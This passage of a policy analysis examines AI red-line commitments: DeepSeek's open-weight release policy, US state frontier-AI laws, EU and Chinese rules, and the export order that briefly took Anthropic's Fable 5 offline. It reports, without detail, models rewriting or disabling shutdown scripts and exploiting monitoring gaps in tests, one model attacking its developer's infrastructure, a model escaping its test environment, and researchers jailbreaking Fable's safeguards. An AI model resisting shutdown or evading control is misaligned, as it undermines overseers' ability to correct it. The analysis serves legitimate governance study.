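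The personal connections are stronger evidence. Brian Tse of Concordia AI and several research scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory have signed IDAIS statements, and Tse had cited the Beijing red lines at the Seoul summit. So people at both organisations knew the scientists' texts well. This makes influence likely, but it doesn't show who wrote the framework's red lines or what they were reading at the time. A citation of the Beijing statement beside those lines, or an account from someone who helped write the framework, would settle whether the statement influenced them.

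Tse also co-wrote, with four others, the V4 Pro assessment that DeepSeek commissioned, so an IDAIS signer was studying the company's model shortly before DeepSeek published its policy. No DeepSeek staff signed the statements, and most of the scientists who signed have had less direct contact with a developer in that position.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS signers to the two organisations | Documented | Tse and several laboratory scientists signed |
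| IDAIS texts to the framework's red lines | Likely | Shared people and similar dangers |
| Framework to DeepSeek's policy | Documented | Guancha reports that the red-line analysis refers to version 2.0 |
| Concordia AI's tests to DeepSeek's policy | Unproven | DeepSeek commissioned the tests, and the results came out about a week earlier |
| DeepSeek's policy to a withheld model | No known case | The policy is only days old |

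The demand also became weaker between the Beijing statement and DeepSeek's policy. The statement rules out certain abilities, whereas DeepSeek considers whether the remaining risk is far enough below a threshold to publish the weights. Under its policy, DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a hosted model with an ability the Beijing statement forbids, if the company considered its filters good enough.

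DeepSeek's categories also differ from the Beijing red lines in what they cover. Its manipulation category is about manipulating the public and important decision-makers, while the Beijing line on deception is about deceiving an AI system's designers and regulators. DeepSeek's four areas do not include nuclear weapons, which the Beijing ban on help with weapons of mass destruction would cover.

### Other reasons DeepSeek may have had

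Chinese regulation explains part of the policy. China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science and technology require review committees to have at least seven members, which is also the minimum for DeepSeek's committee. DeepSeek probably designed its committee with the rules in mind, and the rules may have required it to have one whatever it thought of the scientists' statements.

The government had also given open-weight developers a new reason to look responsible. In October it unexpectedly proposed export controls on AI. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets this as Beijing showing that it could stop the outflow of open models, though it hasn't yet. A developer that screens its own releases can argue that the state doesn't need to do it. This is a plausible motive for DeepSeek's policy, but no official is known to have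 asked the company to adopt it.

European law may have influenced the policy's structure even more. "Systemic risk", the phrase in the policy's title, is a central term in the European Union's AI Act. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out the same four risks as DeepSeek, except that it also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the influence could have been indirect, because Concordia AI follows European practice closely. In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations to attend a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

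Neither the Chinese nor the European rules explain why DeepSeek used the red lines from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework. So the policy probably has several origins, with a committee designed for Chinese rules, risk categories close to the European ones and red lines from that framework.

Concordia AI's test results may also have led DeepSeek to add red lines to its policy. Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with them. Attackers who adapted their methods to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. These results support the policy's main distinction between a hosted model and a downloaded one.

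The shutdown figure is less alarming than it looks. Concordia AI found that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test, and warned readers to interpret the results carefully. It also found that the model had little ability to replicate itself and couldn't carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target without help.

The published results probably didn't prompt the policy, because a week is very little time to write a policy, set up a committee and get managers to agree to both. DeepSeek could have learned of the findings earlier, although Concordia AI says that the company had no chance to revise or veto them. More likely, DeepSeek ordered the assessment and drafted the policy as parts of one plan. It also had an earlier warning in October, when a different Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit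 gaps in monitoring, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

Chinese reporters compared the policy with the recent pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic announced its training delay only three days before DeepSeek published, too late to have been a major cause. DeepSeek more plausibly drew on the American companies' safety frameworks, which had combined dangerous-capability tests with release conditions for years. Its policy differs from those frameworks by focusing on open weights. Most of the strongest American developers don't release the weights of their best models.

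### Does MiniMax's M4 fit the pattern?

MiniMax launched M4 on the same day that DeepSeek published its policy. It is holding back the weights until evaluators finish their work, much as that policy would suggest. It is unlikely that either company copied the other, since both acted on the same day. MiniMax also plans a separate edition for security researchers, which resembles the London statement's request that developers give vetted defenders early access.

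However, MiniMax's decision doesn't show that red lines influenced the company. It is not known to have referred to the scientists' statements or to the framework that DeepSeek uses. If MiniMax ends up keeping the weights private because of an evaluator's findings, that will be good evidence that the tests can stop a release. So far it has only delayed M4's release, and the model's attack on MiniMax's own infrastructure during tests is enough to explain the delay.

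### Where the policy stops short

The tiers depend on what competitors have already released. A reasonable argument for this is that publishing a model weaker than one already available gives criminals little they don't have. But if several developers reason this way, the limit rises each time one of them takes a risk. For example, Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 gave DeepSeek more room to publish models with hacking abilities without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek's promise to record cumulative risk could counteract this, but the tiers don't take that risk into account.

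Progress in closed models has a similar effect. As they improve, an open-weight model needs more dangerous abilities to reach L3, the only tier that explicitly requires a documented safety margin. An L2 model still needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. The policy is less clear about what that analysis must show, beyond the general rule that DeepSeek won't go ahead if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

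The red lines are supposed to provide the fixed limit that the tiers lack. But according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. Without numbers, an outsider can't tell how large a "sufficient" margin is, and two careful analysts could disagree about the same model. Numbers have limits too, since a precise score on a poor test can be misleading.

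DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release. In the model card, the document that accompanies a new model, the company must confirm that it carried out the assessment, summarise the results and give its reasons for release. This improves transparency, but the company chooses what goes into the summary. The Shanghai signers wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, and a margin recorded only in internal files doesn't meet that standard.

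The tests may underestimate the danger. Testing without the hosted filters shows how the model behaves when first downloaded, but a determined user can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek says its licence and terms of use cover the harms it tests for, but it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Licence terms are also unlikely to deter criminals.

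Everyone with a guaranteed seat on the ethics committee works for DeepSeek, including people from the product and model teams, who have reason to want a release. Separating testers from release managers helps, but no outsider has a veto. Liu questions whether companies will keep safety rules they wrote themselves when those conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek would face that conflict if its next model were the best in the world at something dangerous, because its users would also want to download that model most.

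DeepSeek is not known to have withheld a model under the policy. Such a decision could be hard for outsiders to detect, because the company promises a model card for each model it releases but nothing comparable for those it withholds.

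## Where governments have turned safety promises into duties

The scientists addressed most of their demands to governments, and several governments now have laws that cover the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union requires developers to reduce serious risks and can order a model off its market. China checks public AI services before launch, mainly for unlawful content. None of these laws includes a list of abilities that no model may have, like the one in the Beijing red lines.

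The US government did force two frontier models offline in June 2026, but it used export-control rules rather than an AI safety law.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main duty | Largest penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (from January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | None in the law itself |
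| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same limits | Same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if the company has not filed its statement |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027 and 2028) | Same limits | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Only if the company has not filed its statement |
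| EU, AI Act (model duties from August 2025) | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU; strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| China, generative AI measures (from August 2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Control content; pass a security assessment and register | Set mostly by other laws | Authorities can suspend the service |

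### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first. New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share much of its wording. The revenue limit probably exempts Chinese start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax from the main duties. Developers below the revenue limit still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model if their models are above the computing limit.

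A large developer's framework must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and protection of model weights. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers the subjects of the Beijing lines on weapons and cyberattacks but does not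 mention self-improvement. However, a company must assess the risks of internal use, where self-improvement would happen.

The clause on deception comes close to the fifth Beijing line. It applies when a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer must report the deception within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but may keep using the model.

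Illinois went further than the other two in checking compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The framework and audit duties start in 2028. In the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text, auditors can't have a financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on the result. They see unredacted documents, and the company publishes a redacted copy of their report. But they check whether companies meet "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), not whether those standards are high enough.

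Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states anyway. The federal government may still contest these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

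### How a company's own threshold becomes enforceable

The state laws let a company choose its own threshold, then penalise it for ignoring that threshold. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue writes in its framework that it will not release a model that completes more than three of ten simulated attacks on company networks. If its next model completes five and the developer releases it anyway, it could face a penalty.

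If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its own framework. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, and New York's can do the same from 2027. If the company also announces that it followed the framework, the false statement is a further violation. No law required the company to choose three attacks, but the number has legal force once it is in the framework.

The company can also raise the limit to six and then release the model. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. It doesn't need a regulator's consent, and the laws set no waiting period, so it could release the model before the public learns about the change. Until it published the new framework, the company couldn't honestly claim to meet the old limit still posted on its website. An Illinois auditor would later see both versions, but would have no breach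 to report if the company had made and published the change properly.

The states require companies to explain how they update their frameworks but don't require a notice period. A developer could add one to its own framework, for example 90 days before any weaker limit takes effect. Skipping the notice would then break both the framework and the law.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a precise limit can lead to a lawsuit, while a vague commitment to "appropriate" safeguards is hard to break. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a framework for their legal duties separate from their main safety policy. A promise that appears only in the main policy may fall outside the duty to comply, though the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to it. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge in February 2026, less than two months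 after the California law took effect. Even if the pledge had been part of the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification.

The fines are small for these companies. OpenAI's revenue averaged about $3 million an hour in the second quarter of 2026, so California's maximum penalty for one violation equals roughly twenty minutes of sales. Companies probably worry more that a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and might force them to make internal documents public.

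### The ban New York removed

The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was closer to a red line because it prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called such obligations "fundamentally different" from duties to describe risks (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

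Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March amendments replaced the ban with California's approach. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and the maximum for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

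California had gone through much the same process. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a State Assembly committee analysis described the bill that followed as taking "a very light-touch approach".

Hochul's objection was reasonable, because "unreasonable risk" is as hard to measure as "unduly" or "substantially" in the Beijing text, and a developer could learn what it meant only by being sued. But the amendment let each company write its own limit instead of setting a more specific one.

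### Europe: a regulator that can question the threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. The $2 billion developer in the example above could be fined up to $60 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

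The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power none of the three states gave its officials. Such an order applies only to the European market, so the provider could keep selling the model elsewhere.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. Signatories define tiers of risk in advance and decide what level is acceptable. They may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

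So far this resembles the Seoul commitments, but signatories also send the Commission's AI Office their frameworks, any updates and a report on each model. A company can still raise its own limit, as in California, but the office sees the change and can argue that the company no longer reduces systemic risk as Article 55 requires. Enforcement depends largely on whether the office has enough experts and political support to challenge an American developer over a limit the company considers safe.

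The Act does ban some uses of AI outright, such as social scoring and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images. Violations carry fines of up to 7% of turnover. These bans are closer to the Global Call's suggested line on mass surveillance than to anything in the Beijing list.

### China's rules and its new benchmark

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in the mainland. The measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there, and so don't govern training runs or internal use as such. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can order corrections or suspend the service.

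This gives Chinese regulators more control over a launch than any American state has. But the measures mainly concern discrimination, privacy, intellectual property, and content that threatens state power or social order. A model that gave politically acceptable answers could satisfy most of these rules and still be able to copy itself or attack a network. Version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) does cover loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it only makes recommendations.

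The benchmark that regulators began building in July 2026 seems likely to continue this emphasis. Chen reports that a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, and will test content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. A 2024 Chinese technical standard also lists 31 risks in five categories, most of them about content and people's rights. The match suggests that the benchmark will mostly measure risks that China already regulates.

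None of the six dimensions corresponds directly to a Beijing red line. Tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) would be relevant to the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks, because they show how easily a user could reach a dangerous ability. Tests of trustworthiness might catch some deception, depending on their design. There is no known published result that would stop a release.

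### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

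The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often sent such letters about semiconductors for China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Only ten days earlier, the president had signed an executive order creating a mechanism for voluntary cooperation on releases, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

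The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, so it fits poorly with an order covering nearly every foreigner.

It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable user receives answers and never sees the model's weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can train an imitation on a very large number of answers. But the rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as released just because someone might reconstruct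 its source code. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, and the controls ended before any known ruling.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to Amazon researchers finding a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the order was poorly targeted, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

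The government has explained less. On 18 June, members of Congress raised questions about what looked like a significant new use of export-control powers, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

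Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June to let trusted partners use Mythos 5. He wrote in a letter that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Lutnick confirmed this publicly (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

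By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

The order changed a deployment decision within hours, which no scientists' statement is known to have done. It is also a partial precedent for the immediate shutdown that the Oxford signers wanted. But it could work only because Anthropic hosted the model and had not published the weights.

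The order also did not enforce a red line, because it restricted who could use the models, not what the models could do. Anthropic could therefore lawfully have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any text by scientists influenced the order.

### Bills before Congress

Three federal proposals would give the government a clearer basis for such decisions. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

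- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is the closest to the Oxford statement's Chinese text, in which developers must satisfy regulators first.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which comes near the purpose of the red line on self-improvement. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
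- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though it would still let the government block a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act would make more incidents reportable than the state laws do. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas the states require death or bodily injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to the federal government even though it injured nobody. The commentary also notes that the government could see far more than it could act on, because its stronger powers depend on large-scale harm.

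### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, no such agreement exists. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". Even if governments met his schedule, they would finish almost a year after the Global Call's deadline, and the framework might not prohibit anything.

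The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, comes closest to being an international text that both governments and developers have accepted. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They committed to outside testing and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, according to Stanciuc. Each company still decides for itself what level of risk is unacceptable.

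The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Most frontier developers are based in those two countries, so even if the Paris text had been strict, no government would have promised to enforce it against most of them. A small group can still develop reporting methods that others later adopt, as happened with the state laws.

### Did any drafter use a scientists' statement?

None of the American laws appears to rely on a scientists' red-line statement. The findings in SB 53 credit a report by the governor's expert working group and say that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". New York's amendment repeats the point about company practice. Scientists' warnings had reached California's legislators, since the Assembly's analysis says SB 1047 was meant to prevent harms "many experts have warned of", and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart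 Russell had publicly supported the bill. But the governor vetoed it, and SB 53, which replaced it, took its central duty from the companies' own documents.

The EU code is more closely linked to the scientists' red lines than the Seoul commitments or the state laws are. Bengio, an IDAIS convener, was one of the chairs who drafted its safety and security chapter. The chapter's description of loss of control mentions self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking, and separate entries deal with weapons and cyberattacks. Together these cover the subjects of all five Beijing red lines.

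This makes it likely that the scientists' discussions had some influence on the code, but it doesn't show that anyone used the statement itself. Bengio was one of several chairs, hundreds of organisations and experts commented on the drafts, and he had written about these dangers elsewhere. Like the Seoul commitments, the code limits the remaining risk and doesn't forbid the abilities themselves.

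### Voluntary rules or law?

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors of the three state laws said that the pacing framework they wanted from the companies should not replace government action. They also expected AI to advance faster than governments can respond, which supporters of voluntary rules can cite in their favor.

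Developers also know their models better than legislators do, and they can change a test within days when a model learns to cheat on it. The Fable 5 order shows what can go wrong when officials act without settled criteria. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers, because every model's safeguards have narrow weaknesses.

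But Anthropic concluded from the episode that the power to block unsafe deployments should be written into law, with a transparent process and equal rules for all frontier developers. Its support weakens the claim that developers need freedom from law to be careful. It doesn't prove that the rules would be good, because a leading company may benefit from rules that burden its rivals.

Companies have also weakened their voluntary pledges to pause as they approached dangerous thresholds, which is where the red lines matter, and have cited competition as a reason. Law can weaken that reason by holding competitors to the same limit, at least within one country. It also applies to companies that refuse to sign voluntary commitments.

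On balance, the case for law is stronger, provided that a company can't loosen a limit just before its model crosses it. A legislature could let developers write the tests and numbers, since they are better placed to do so, but require a regulator's consent or a long notice period before any threshold rises. The London signers' legal compact, with thresholds set jointly by governments and developers, could work this way. Companies would lose some flexibility, and a slow regulator could delay harmless changes. The three state laws already make a company's own threshold enforceable, so they would need to add only the control on raising it.
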